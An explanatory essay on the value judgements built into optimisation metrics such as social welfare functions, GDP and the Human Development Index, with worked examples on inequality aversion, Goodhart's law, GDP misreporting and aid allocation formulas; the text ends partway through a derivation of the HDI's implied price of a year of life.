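# Value choices in the metrics that guide public policy and automated allocation

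## What an optimisation metric is and where value choices enter

An optimisation metric is a number that a policy or system is designed to maximise or minimise, or that it uses to rank options. Finance ministries track gross domestic product, the market value of what a country produces in a year. Regulators compare the money value of a rule's benefits with its costs. Health services ask how many years of life, adjusted for their quality, a medicine adds. For goods such as a donated liver or a place in a homeless shelter, the metric is often a prioritisation score, a figure for each person that determines the order in which people receive an offer.

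The mathematics behind many optimisation metrics developed alongside state planning. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes how, during the Second World War, mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began to look for the best large-scale policies on limited budgets, for problems ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces. The paper catalogues the judgements that somebody has to make before any such calculation can start.

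### From options to a choice

The steps are the same whether the decision concerns a tax or a hospital bed. Somebody lists the options and predicts the outcomes of each. A formula called an objective function then turns each option's outcomes into a single number. Options that violate a constraint, such as a budget or a legal limit, are ruled out, and the option with the best number is chosen from the rest.

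In *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) write the general problem as maximising W(U(x)) subject to x being in S. The variable x lists what each person receives, U converts that into each person's utility (how well off it leaves them), and S is the set of allocations that resources and rules permit. W is a social welfare function, which ranks states of society by combining the well-being of the people in them.

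The running example is a bank that decides on mortgages. Each option is a combination of approvals and refusals across all the applicants, and the loans together must not exceed the bank's funds. A machine learning model estimates how likely each applicant is to default. The bank then calculates a loan's expected utility for that applicant by weighting the utilities of repaying and defaulting by their probabilities. The model supplies only the probabilities. Somebody has to decide how bad a default is for a family, whether shareholders count, and whether a poorer applicant should get the loan despite a somewhat higher risk, and write those decisions into U and W.

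Whether a value is part of the objective or a constraint also affects the outcome. Laufer and colleagues describe a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats and otherwise maximises profit. The developer will tend to build only the minimum, because a constraint gives no reason to exceed it. Similarly, a city can hire private bus firms that maximise profit subject to a promised level of access for poor districts, or run an agency that maximises access subject to a budget. Both approaches take account of access and money, but they may produce very different bus networks.

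"Optimal" therefore means best by a given formula among given options. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the worst plan optimal. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, given a narrow enough list of options and a suitable objective.

### Five places where a value enters

A value choice can enter a metric through what it counts, whose outcomes it counts, how it converts different goods into one unit, how it adds up gains across people, and what period it covers.

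Every metric leaves things out. A transit model may reduce a bus to its capacity, route and fuel level, which is usually harmless. But a manager at a shirt company who picks a textile supplier on cost alone may end up with a factory where working conditions are dangerous, and the formula doesn't show whether the manager overlooked the conditions or chose not to look. Agreeing to measure well-being also leaves much unsettled. Psychologists measure it as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling, as satisfaction with one's life, or as good functioning, and the choice determines some findings in advance. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova observes in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* that researchers using a purely hedonic measure can never find that a tortured artist is doing well, however warmly the artist endorses her own life.

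Choosing whom a metric counts is also a value choice. A factory's profit leaves out effects on people downstream who drink from the river, and a national total usually leaves out foreigners. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that people may hold quite different views on whether past and future generations, or other forms of life, should be counted.

Most decisions involve several goods, and combining them into a single number requires a rate of exchange between them. Car makers advertise safety, but driving any car carries some risk, so they must be trading safety against speed, comfort and price at some rate, even if they don't state it. Analysts take their rates from market prices, surveys of what people would pay, or expert judgement. The makers of an index often give each component the same weight, which still fixes how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

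A metric that counts future effects also needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses are marked down. At 1 per cent a year, a loss of £100 a century from now counts as about £37 today; at 5 per cent it counts as 76 pence. This choice can matter a great deal in climate economics. An earlier version of *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) explains that in models such as DICE, a planner minimises the discounted sum of the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. The planner takes a position on future people through the discount rate, and on the poor by adding up world output without regard to who loses it.

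### Rules for summing across people

Economists have developed the theory of summing further than that of the other four choices. The crudest rule adds up incomes. A utilitarian rule adds up well-being, so an extra pound counts for more where it does more good, which is normally among the poor. A prioritarian rule also gives more weight to a gain in well-being when it goes to someone badly off. Maximin ranks options only by how well the worst-off person fares. Chen and Hooker trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is acceptable only to the extent that it benefits the worst-off.

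In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson put a range of these positions into one formula. For incomes y, with the sum running over everyone:

W = Σ y^(1−e) / (1−e), and W = Σ log y when e = 1.

The parameter e measures inequality aversion, or how much total income one would give up for a more equal distribution. An extra pound for a person with income y raises W by y^(−e). This is the person's welfare weight, which determines how much a gain to them counts relative to the same gain to someone else. At e = 0, every pound counts the same. At e = 1, a pound for someone with an income of 10 counts four times as much as a pound for someone with an income of 40, and at e = 2 it counts sixteen times as much. As e grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

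Take two possible societies of three people, one with incomes of 10, 10 and 40, the other with 16, 16 and 20.

| Rule | (10, 10, 40) | (16, 16, 20) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income (e = 0) | 60 | 52 | first |
| Atkinson, e = 0.5 | 25.30 | 24.94 | first |
| Atkinson, e = 1 | 8.29 | 8.54 | second |
| Maximin | 10 | 16 | second |

The ranking reverses at an e of about 0.62, though nobody's income changes. Atkinson also showed how to convert W into money by finding the income that would give the same W if everyone had it. At e = 1, that income is 15.9 for the first society, whose mean income is 20, and 17.2 for the second, whose mean is 17.3. Someone who chooses e = 1 would therefore accept losing about a fifth of the first society's income if the rest were shared equally.

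There are two ways to interpret e. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, treats W as the evaluation of an independent judge who states a value judgement openly, and warns against reading it as a sum of people's utilities. But a utilitarian who believes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income can use the same formula with e = 1, and for that person e is a guess about psychology. Two analysts may therefore agree on the value of e but disagree about what kind of evidence could change it. Any positive e also implies that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person is an improvement as long as they do not change places, and not everyone accepts this judgement. Creedy's counterexample is a transfer from the richest person to the second richest, which widens the gap between those two and everybody else.

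In 1975 the American economist Arthur Okun devised a way to ask people for their e. Respondents imagine money being carried from a rich family to a poor one in a leaky bucket, and state the largest leak they would accept. For small transfers, the largest acceptable leak, as a share b of the money, satisfies (rich income / poor income)^e = 1/(1−b). Okun imagined one family on $45,000 and four on $5,000 each, and would have accepted a leak of 60 per cent, which puts his e at about 0.43.

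*Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, collects later attempts to estimate e, and the results conflict. In a survey of 3,000 Finnish adults, fewer than 30 per cent backed a transfer from the top tenth of earners to the bottom tenth if half the money would be lost along the way, which suggests a median e below 0.5. When the researchers showed the same people whole income distributions, most chose the least unequal one, and the median e was three or more. A typical respondent therefore prefers (10, 10, 40) according to the first answer and (16, 16, 20) according to the second.

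Institutions that allocate scarce goods often rank people directly instead of using a social welfare function. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, describes three common rules, which give priority by need (whoever is worst off now), by outcome (whoever will be best off afterwards), or by gain (whoever improves most). Suppose a treatment would take one patient from 2 to 4 on a health scale, another from 5 to 9, and a third from 8 to 10. The treatment would go to the first patient under the need rule, the third under the outcome rule, and the second under the gain rule. Homelessness services in most of the United States mainly use need, selective schools may use outcome, and battlefield triage uses gain.

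Appealing to equality does not settle such conflicts, because a policy can equalise different things. Manski points out that if a treatment works better in some groups than in others, treating every group at the same rate produces unequal health, so equalising health would require treating some groups at higher rates than others.

### Tests that try to avoid the weighing

Economists in the 1930s hoped to judge policies without comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The Pareto test allows this by counting a change as an improvement if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. But it cannot rank (10, 10, 40) against (16, 16, 20), because a move in either direction hurts somebody, as nearly every real policy does.

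Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In a move from (16, 16, 20) to (10, 10, 40), the third person gains 20 and the other two lose 12 between them, so the winner could repay the 12 and keep 8. The move passes even if the winner repays nothing. The reverse move fails. The test therefore ranks these societies as total income does, giving every pound the same weight, as someone with an e of zero would. Kaldor and Hicks argued that economists should study the size of the total and leave its distribution to separate transfers. That would be a good argument if governments routinely made those transfers, but where they do not, the losers go uncompensated.

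The bias grows when analysts measure gains by willingness to pay, because the rich can pay more for the same benefit. The earlier version of Manski's paper discusses a review of criminal justice research by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who concede that such an analysis would move police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They still defend the method, arguing that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but Manski regards such redistribution as a fiction.

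### Can the analyst stay neutral?

The 1930s economists were reacting to an attack by Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics. Many English economists then held that a pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so redistribution raises total satisfaction if it does not harm production. Robbins (1932) accepted that each person values successive units of a good less and less, but denied that this tells us how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If A and B disagree about who gets more satisfaction from an income, he argued, no observation can decide between them. If a visitor from another civilisation claimed that his caste got ten times as much pleasure as others from the same income, we might call the claim hateful but could not refute it. Robbins concluded that comparisons between people are "essentially normative", whereas economics is "neutral as between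 ends". He thought it convenient to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and objected only to calling that assumption scientific.

Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 argued that economists could work with values without endorsing them. Society supplies the social welfare function, and the economist works out which policies rank highest under it. Samuelson thought it legitimate to trace the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet several reasonable conditions at once, which convinced many that no such function could exist. The memoir *Abram Bergson*, from the National Academies Press, calls this a confusion between two different things. Arrow asked how to derive a social ranking from any set of individual rankings, whereas Bergson took the ethical judgement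 as given. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) also defend the Bergson–Samuelson approach at length.

In practice, no one has a ready-made function to optimise. Manski concedes that economists have had to conjecture one, and worries that their conjectures are often far from what people want. The Finnish answers suggest that asking people directly may not help much.

The division of labour also works only if the value judgements are few and easy to separate from the facts. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, denies that they are. For example, he expects economists to disagree about whether it is a value judgement to say that people with less than five dollars a day live in poverty. Alexandrova calls empirical hypotheses of this sort mixed claims, meaning that the definition of at least one variable presupposes a judgement about what is good, as in "unemployment lowers well-being".

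An old remedy is to restate such claims as conditionals, such as "if well-being means life satisfaction, then unemployment lowers it". Alexandrova replies that somebody must still choose the "if", and that similar choices recur down to the details of a study's protocol. Leaving them all to philosophers or voters would waste what scientists learn about values from knowing the facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what institutions do to orphans. She would therefore keep mixed claims in science, but she sees two dangers. Researchers may impose a conception of the good that the people they study have reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they hold one. She illustrates the second danger with a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She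 recommends making the hidden judgements explicit, checking whether the results hold despite disagreement about them, and consulting the people concerned.

*Values in science* (Peters, 2020) defends stating findings conditionally, in the form "if we adopt this definition, then this result follows". An openly stated condition tells readers which definition a finding depends on, and a researcher may choose a definition merely because nobody has studied it yet. This defence seems right for a journal article, but it helps less with a metric in use. A ministry that funds one project and turns down another has acted on a particular definition, so it can no longer leave open whether to adopt it.

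### Goodhart's law and the wrong objective

A metric can fail even when everyone accepts the values in it. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. It usually happens when the metric is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what matters, and people have a reason to move the proxy. For example, hospital managers who answer for waiting times may find ways to shorten the recorded wait without treating anyone sooner.

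It can also happen when nobody cheats, because selecting harder on a noisy estimate also selects more of the noise. Investors who used Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a portfolio estimated each asset's return, and the method put too much money into the assets with the largest errors in their estimates. Laufer and colleagues report that the resulting portfolios did worse than splitting the money equally.

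The shirt-maker's mistake is of another kind. The cost figures for cloth were accurate before anyone minimised them and stayed accurate afterwards. Nobody manipulated them, and the company faithfully pursued an objective that left out the workers. To tell the two failures apart, one can ask whether the number was a good guide before anyone used it as a target. If it was, audits, surprise checks or a different indicator may make it reliable again. If it never was, more accurate data will only help the company find the cheapest factory sooner, even if that factory is dangerous, so the objective function has to be changed first.

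## Gross domestic product as a measure of national success

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. It leaves out the flour that a baker turns into bread, because the price of the bread already includes it. According to *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), a report that the UN Secretary-General commissioned, policymakers use GDP to spot recessions and allocate resources, international organisations group countries by it, and the public treats it as shorthand for progress. Few governments maximise GDP outright, but many set targets for its growth, and several funding formulas rank countries or regions by it.

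### How statisticians build it

The most familiar method adds up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is what the government spends on goods, services and employees, and X − M is exports minus imports. G leaves out pensions and benefits, which only pass money from one person to another. Adding up the incomes that people and firms earn from production should give the same total, though in practice the two totals rarely match. For the third quarter of 2025, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 4.4 per cent measured by spending and 2.4 per cent measured by income.

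Written as an objective function, GDP is the sum of quantities multiplied by prices for everything inside the production boundary, the line between activities that count as production and those that do not. The System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for such statistics, defines this boundary. Under the 2008 edition, as CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA* sets out, production includes whatever people supply to others, the goods they make for their own use, the work of paid domestic staff, and the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves. Statisticians therefore estimate a rent for owner-occupied homes. Unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare are excluded.

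Economists have not always counted imputed rent. Simon Kuznets left it out of the first official US estimates of national income, which he directed. He put it at about $2.7 billion for 1930 in *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934), but doubted that people take part in the nation's economic life by owning a home in the way they do by working for a wage.

GDP weights the goods and services it counts by their market prices. A thousand pounds' worth of cosmetic surgery adds as much to GDP as a thousand pounds' worth of childhood vaccines. An antibiotic that costs £5 adds £5, even if the patient would have given everything they owned for it. The OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources* describes this as measuring exchange value, which is fundamentally different from the welfare value that environmental economists try to estimate.

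Most public services have no market price, so statisticians usually value them by adding up the cost of wages, materials, and wear on buildings and equipment. By this method, a hospital that cures more patients with the same staff counts as producing no more than before, and an overstaffed office counts as producing more than a lean one that does the same work. Some countries count activities instead. When British schools closed in the spring of 2020, teachers were still paid, but statisticians recorded a steep fall in education output because they counted pupils taught. A measure based purely on cost would have shown almost no change.

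The last step removes inflation. US GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 8.3 per cent in that same third quarter of 2025, or 4.4 per cent after the Bureau of Economic Analysis adjusted for prices. This adjustment requires judgement too. If a new laptop costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, somebody has to decide how much to count the extra speed as additional output. The best cost-of-living index available to Kuznets in 1934 covered only urban wage earners and took its weights from a survey fifteen years old. The income that Americans received had fallen by 40 per cent in dollars between 1929 and 1932, and his rough adjustment suggested that its purchasing power might have fallen by 25 per cent.

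### When a parent's care becomes a nursery place

Suppose a village has a GDP of $1,000,000, and ten parents look after their own small children without pay. They then set up a nursery and staff it themselves. Each parent pays $10,000 a year in fees and earns $10,000 a year in wages. The same adults look after the same children for the same hours, and no family has more money than before.

| | Before | After | Growth |
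|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | 10% |
| GDP plus unpaid care, valued at the nursery's fee | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 | 0% |

In a more realistic case, a parent pays the fee and takes an outside job producing goods worth $40,000. GDP then rises by $50,000, but $10,000 of that is care the child was already getting, so the increase overstates the $40,000 of new output by a quarter.

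The effect is large enough to matter nationally. *What's the Value of US Household Production* (Conversable Economist, 2017) reports estimates by Benjamin Bridgman of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, who multiplied the hours Americans spend on housework, cooking, shopping and childcare by the wages of people paid to do such work. The result fell from 37 per cent of GDP in 1965 to 23 per cent in 2014, mainly because more women had taken paid jobs. These figures imply that GDP plus household work would have grown about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP alone, before adjusting for prices.

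The same article argues that the exclusion doesn't belittle those who do this work, since GDP covers market transactions and housework isn't one. But the SNA also includes the housing that homeowners provide for themselves and the food that farmers grow and eat, neither of which involves a market transaction. The better defence is practical, because estimates of unpaid work depend heavily on the assumed wage, and including them would make a slump in paid employment harder to see. The 2008 SNA adds that if cooking one's own dinner counted as production, almost every adult would count as employed and measured unemployment would nearly disappear. These are good reasons to exclude unpaid work when managing a recession, but they are much weaker when a finance minister uses GDP to compare a parental leave scheme with subsidised nurseries, because GDP leaves out care by parents and is therefore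 biased towards the nurseries.

### Whose income, and at what cost to nature

GDP counts a dollar of output the same whoever receives it, which corresponds to an inequality aversion of zero in Atkinson's formula. Leaving aside income that goes abroad or stays inside companies, GDP growth is therefore an average of each person's income growth, weighted by their share of total income.

In a country where the richest tenth of people receive 40 per cent of all income, a policy that raises their incomes by 10 per cent and leaves everyone else's unchanged adds 4 per cent to total income. A policy that instead raises the incomes of the other nine-tenths by 5 per cent adds 3 per cent, so a government that maximises GDP picks the first. If each person's percentage gain had the same weight, the average gain would be 1 per cent under the first policy and 4.5 per cent under the second. This equal weighting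 corresponds to an inequality aversion of 1.

The word "gross" means that statisticians do not subtract the machines and buildings that wear out during production. They also do not subtract the oil, fish or timber that a country uses up. Suppose an oil exporter with a GDP of $100 billion loses $15 billion to wear and tear and pumps out oil reserves worth $20 billion. Its net domestic product (NDP), which deducts wear and tear, is $85 billion under the 2008 rules, and would be $65 billion if the oil were deducted as well. A government can therefore raise GDP by pumping oil faster, until the reserves run out.

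### From Kuznets's warning to a world standard

During the Depression, the US Senate asked for figures on national income, and it received Kuznets's report in January 1934. His final estimates showed that the income the country produced had fallen from $83 billion in 1929 to $39 billion in 1932. Wages in basic industries had fallen by 60 per cent, while income from property had fallen by only 30 per cent. Kuznets cared about distribution as well as the total. According to Columbia University Press' *"National Income" in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences*, distribution took up almost half of an encyclopaedia entry he wrote on national income.

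Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces several of the warnings in the Senate report. Kuznets complained that people read notions of welfare into the figures regardless of how the estimator had defined them. They would infer, for example, that a nation with twice the income of another was twice as well off. His best-known remark is that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The full sentence, which the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes, ends with "as defined above".

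Kuznets still wanted a measure closer to welfare. By 1937 he wanted estimates that subtracted whatever a more enlightened society would regard as a disservice, beginning with armaments. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle on why this view lost. With war approaching, the president would soon need to know how much the economy could produce in total, and a measure that subtracted armaments would not show that. American and British officials built their wartime accounts around total output, including military spending.

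After the war these accounts spread through the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe, which needed comparable figures from the countries it helped. The first SNA followed in 1953, and van de Ven (2022) lists revisions in 1968, 1993 and 2008.

### Growth figures that misled

In July 2016, Ireland's statistics office announced that the economy had grown by 26.3 per cent in 2015, although employment had risen by less than 3 per cent. The economist Paul Krugman called the figure "leprechaun economics", but the office had followed the international rules. A few multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, and economists trace much of the jump to Apple. Once an Irish company owned the designs, goods that a contractor made in Asia could count as Irish exports, and the profits as Irish output.

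Gross national income (GNI), an older measure that adds income from abroad to GDP and subtracts income that flows out, did not solve the problem. It excludes profits that belong to foreign shareholders, but the accounts recorded a large part of the Irish subsidiaries' earnings as depreciation of their intellectual property, which GNI, like GDP, doesn't deduct. In 2017 the Irish office therefore introduced modified gross national income, or GNI*, which subtracts the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft, along with the retained profits of companies that had moved only their headquarters to Ireland. GNI* for 2016 was €189 billion, against a GDP of €276 billion. The same government debt was 73 per cent of GDP but 106 per cent of GNI*, a difference that could change a lender's conclusions considerably.

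Some governments have a reason to inflate their GDP figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* (Martinez, 2022) tests whether they do by comparing official GDP with satellite measurements of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Night-time light increases with economic activity and is hard for a statistics ministry to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In the Becker Friedman Institute's example, true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Over the 21 years of the study, an exaggeration of that size would make the economy look about 15 per cent larger than it was.

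The gap remained when Martinez controlled for economic structure and level of development, either of which might change how much light growth produces in autocracies. It was also wider where leaders had more to gain from exaggerating or faced weaker checks, as one would expect if manipulation is the cause. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because estimates that let the link between light and output vary by country are markedly smaller.

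China shows how a growth target can produce both false figures and wasteful projects. The central government announces a national target each year, and provinces and cities set their own. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Local officials also supplied the data used to judge their performance. For years the provinces' figures added up to more than the national total, and the national statistics bureau adjusted them downwards. In 2019 Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song used tax records to argue that these adjustments had become too small after 2008, and that official growth from then until 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year too high.

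False reporting is one example of Goodhart's law. An official can also meet a growth target honestly by borrowing money to build a road that hardly anyone will use, because GDP counts the construction as investment at its full cost. In late 2013 China's Communist Party told its personnel departments to stop judging local leaders by growth alone, and the national statistics bureau later took over the calculation of provincial GDP. The second reform makes it harder to invent output, but it doesn't stop officials from raising GDP through wasteful construction.

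### GDP as an allocation rule

Some institutions use national accounts to decide who gets money. The World Bank lends to poor countries on easy terms through its International Development Association (IDA). A country normally qualifies if its GNI per head is below a cutoff ($1,325 for the fiscal year that began in July 2025) and it cannot borrow on ordinary terms. The cutoff gives priority by need, with average income as the proxy, so two countries with the same average look equally needy even if one has far more people in extreme poverty.

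IDA divides much of its money among eligible countries by a formula that gives much less weight to need than to performance. In the version adopted in 2017, a country's share is proportional to its population, to the cube of a performance rating that mostly reflects the quality of its policies and institutions, and to its income per head raised to the power of −0.125. A country half as rich as another gets only 9 per cent more per person, while one with a rating of 4 gets 2.4 times as much as one with a rating of 3. The defence is that aid does more good where governments use it well, but the choice leaves people under bad governments with less aid.

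A cutoff of this kind also gives governments a reason to report lower incomes. An earlier version of the night-lights study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (Martinez, 2017), found that GDP overstatement was larger after a country became ineligible for foreign aid, when a higher figure no longer put its aid at risk.

The European Union sorts its regions by GDP per head, adjusted for differences in price levels. For the 2021–2027 budget, regions below 75 per cent of the EU average count as less developed, those between 75 and 100 per cent as transition regions, and the rest as more developed. The category affects how much money a region gets and what share of a project's cost the EU will pay. That share is up to 85 per cent in less developed regions and usually 40 per cent in more developed ones.

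Two features of the rule can make a region look richer than its residents are. First, a region's GDP includes what commuters produce there, but it is divided only by the number of residents. If a city of 100,000 people has 50,000 working residents and 50,000 commuters, each producing €60,000 a year, its GDP per head is €60,000, although its residents produce only €30,000 per head. Second, the cutoff moves with the average. When ten mostly poorer countries joined the EU in 2004, the average fell, and some regions in Germany, Spain and elsewhere rose above 75 per cent of it without becoming richer. The EU gave them temporary aid to soften the loss of eligibility, tacitly admitting that their needs had not changed.

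### Two attempts to change the formula

The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the SNA in March 2025. SNA News and Notes' *UNSC Endorses Proposed Changes to SNA* (2024) summarises the revisions. The most important for the environment is that statisticians will treat the depletion of minerals, energy reserves and biological resources such as fish stocks as a cost of production and deduct it from NDP. The oil exporter above would then report an NDP of $65 billion instead of $85 billion, while its GDP would stay at $100 billion. The size of the deduction also depends on a value choice, the discount rate, because the rules value these resources by their expected future income, discounted to the present. A higher rate reduces the value of oil that would have lasted for decades, and so reduces the recorded cost of using it up.

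Other revisions raise GDP without changing what people get. Suppose a public school spends $10 million a year on staff and materials, and its $50 million building loses $2 million a year to wear. Its measured output today is $12 million. The new rules add a return on the capital tied up in the building. At 4 per cent, that is another $2 million, so the school's measured output rises to $14 million even though it teaches no more than before. Data that companies collect and use in production will count as an investment, and when a firm gathers the data itself, statisticians will value that work at cost as well.

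The new edition also recommends that countries show how income, consumption, saving and wealth are distributed across households, from the poorest tenth to the richest. It only encourages separate accounts, outside GDP, for unpaid household work and free digital services such as Facebook. Countries can ignore any of this because the UN cannot enforce the SNA. Finance Middle East reports that implementation should come by 2029–2030.

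Digital services were one motive for the update. Klyuev and Tebrake, in *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, point out that smartphone apps and artificial intelligence tools did not exist in their present form when the last edition appeared in 2008. A free service has no price to weight it by. The High-Level Expert Group expects much of the value of such services to remain outside headline GDP even after countries adopt the new rules.

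A proposal from Washington in the same month would have changed GDP far more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he would separate government spending from GDP but did not say when, according to *Trump Commerce Secretary Plans to Strip Government Spending From GDP Data* (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two days earlier, Elon Musk, who was then leading an effort to cut federal agencies, had argued that a government can raise GDP by spending on things that do not improve people's lives. *Government spending could be separated from GDP reports* (Boak, 2025) quotes Lutnick's example that buying a tank is GDP but "paying 1,000 people to think about buying a tank is not GDP".

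Musk had identified a real weakness. When statisticians value public services at cost, they cannot tell a useful office from a useless one, and Kuznets too had found no objective way to value services that nobody sells. But leaving government out of GDP would value even useful services at zero. If a teacher moved from a public school to a private one and taught the same class, GDP would rise, just as it does when care moves to a nursery. The timing also invited suspicion, because Lutnick was answering a question about whether the cuts might cause a downturn. Under his definition, the loss of federal jobs would lower GDP only indirectly, as the people who lost them spent less.

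Anyone can already track the private economy separately. Boak notes that GDP reports include extensive detail on government spending, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a figure for final sales to private domestic purchasers, which covers household consumption and business investment in lasting assets. This figure grew at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, when GDP grew at 4.4 per cent. The Bureau still included government spending in headline GDP more than a year after Lutnick's announcement, in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

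### The case for GDP

Defenders of GDP answer most of these criticisms by saying that it measures output, and that people who want to know about welfare should use other measures. The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter of the new SNA, acknowledges the criticism that using GDP to indicate well-being has led to poor policy, but notes that the compilers of national accounts routinely advise against doing so.

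A government needs a measure of output to manage the economy. Policy Research in Macroeconomics gives the example of a recession that cuts GDP by £100 billion. If each pound of public spending eventually raises output by £2.50, a finance ministry needs to spend about £40 billion to make up the loss. It could not do this calculation with an index that mixed output with life expectancy and clean air. Counting unpaid care would not help either, since it generates no wages to spend and no tax revenue.

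GDP is also quick to publish and comparable across countries. The United States normally publishes a first estimate about a month after a quarter ends, whereas Bridgman's figures on household work in 2014 appeared in February 2016. Almost every country follows the same accounting rules, so GDP means roughly the same thing in Kenya as in Norway, although Ireland's case shows that the figures may not be exactly comparable.

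The defence that GDP is only meant to measure output is less convincing as history. Kuznets wanted national income to come closer to measuring welfare, and governments chose total output because they were preparing for war. The defence also does not justify using GDP for other purposes. The warning in the compilers' manual does not bind the World Bank or the European Commission, and a region can still lose funding because commuters who work there raise its GDP per head.

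A bolder defence holds that GDP is a good proxy for welfare. The High-Level Expert Group, which wants governments to look beyond GDP, accepts that rising output has paid for health systems and schools and has indirectly contributed to longer lives, fewer infant deaths and more education. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow tested the idea in 2016 by building a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. Their measure was very highly correlated with GDP per head across countries. If one country has ten times the GDP per head of another, its people probably live longer.

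GDP is a worse proxy when the countries being compared are similar, and a government choosing between policies has to make that kind of close comparison. Jones and Klenow found that Western Europe came much closer to the United States on their measure of welfare than on GDP, because Europeans live longer, work less and have more equal incomes. In 2023, GDP per head, adjusted for prices, was about 50% higher in the United States than in Spain, but life expectancy was more than five years higher in Spain.

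## The Human Development Index and the UN's 2026 dashboard

Statisticians who want a broader measure of progress than GDP can combine several indicators into one index or publish them side by side as a dashboard. The best-known index, the Human Development Index (HDI), combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched it in 1990. In May 2026, the UN Secretary-General's expert group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators.

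### How UNDP calculates the index

UNDP first puts each indicator on a common scale, using a fixed minimum and maximum:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Years of schooling a child can expect | 0 | 18 |
| Average years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 |
| GNI per head, adjusted for price differences | $100 | $75,000 |

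UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give reasons for these limits. No country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20, and 18 years of schooling is enough for a master's degree in most countries. The income minimum is low because the poorest economies produce much that official data miss. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the index. Ireland is one of nine countries over that limit, so at least some of its inflated national income has no effect on its HDI.

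UNDP takes the logarithm of income before applying the formula, on the grounds that each extra dollar does less than the last to expand what people are able to do and be. With income Y, the income index is ln(Y/100) / ln(750), so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much as a rise from $25,000 to $50,000. The two schooling indices are averaged into one. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three results:

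HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Benin's indices for 2023 were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Its HDI is the geometric mean of the three, 0.515. The ordinary average, which UNDP used before 2010, would be 0.525. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever a country's three scores differ, so it favours balanced development.

A country's HDI rank can differ greatly from its income rank. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Brunei ranks 51 places lower on the HDI than on income. Georgia has little more than a quarter of Brunei's income per head and a slightly shorter life expectancy, but it ranks above Brunei because its people spend more years in school.

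The HDI is built from national averages, so it doesn't change if the same income or schooling is shared more equally. UNDP therefore publishes an inequality-adjusted version, which uses Atkinson's formula with an inequality aversion of 1. The adjustment cuts Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. The adjusted index still doesn't show whether the people with the least income also have the least schooling and the shortest lives, because the data on each come from different sources.

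### The implied price of a year of life

The HDI formula implies a price, in income, for a year of life. Suppose schooling stays the same while life expectancy L rises slightly and income falls slightly. Everything else in the formula is constant, so the HDI stays the same if the product (L − 20) × ln(Y/100) does. For small changes, this requires

gain in L / (L − 20) = loss in Y / (Y ln(Y/100))

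The income that the index treats as equal to one more year of life is therefore

Y ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

The ordinary average with the same limits would give a simpler price, Y ln(750) / 65, or about 10 per cent of income everywhere.

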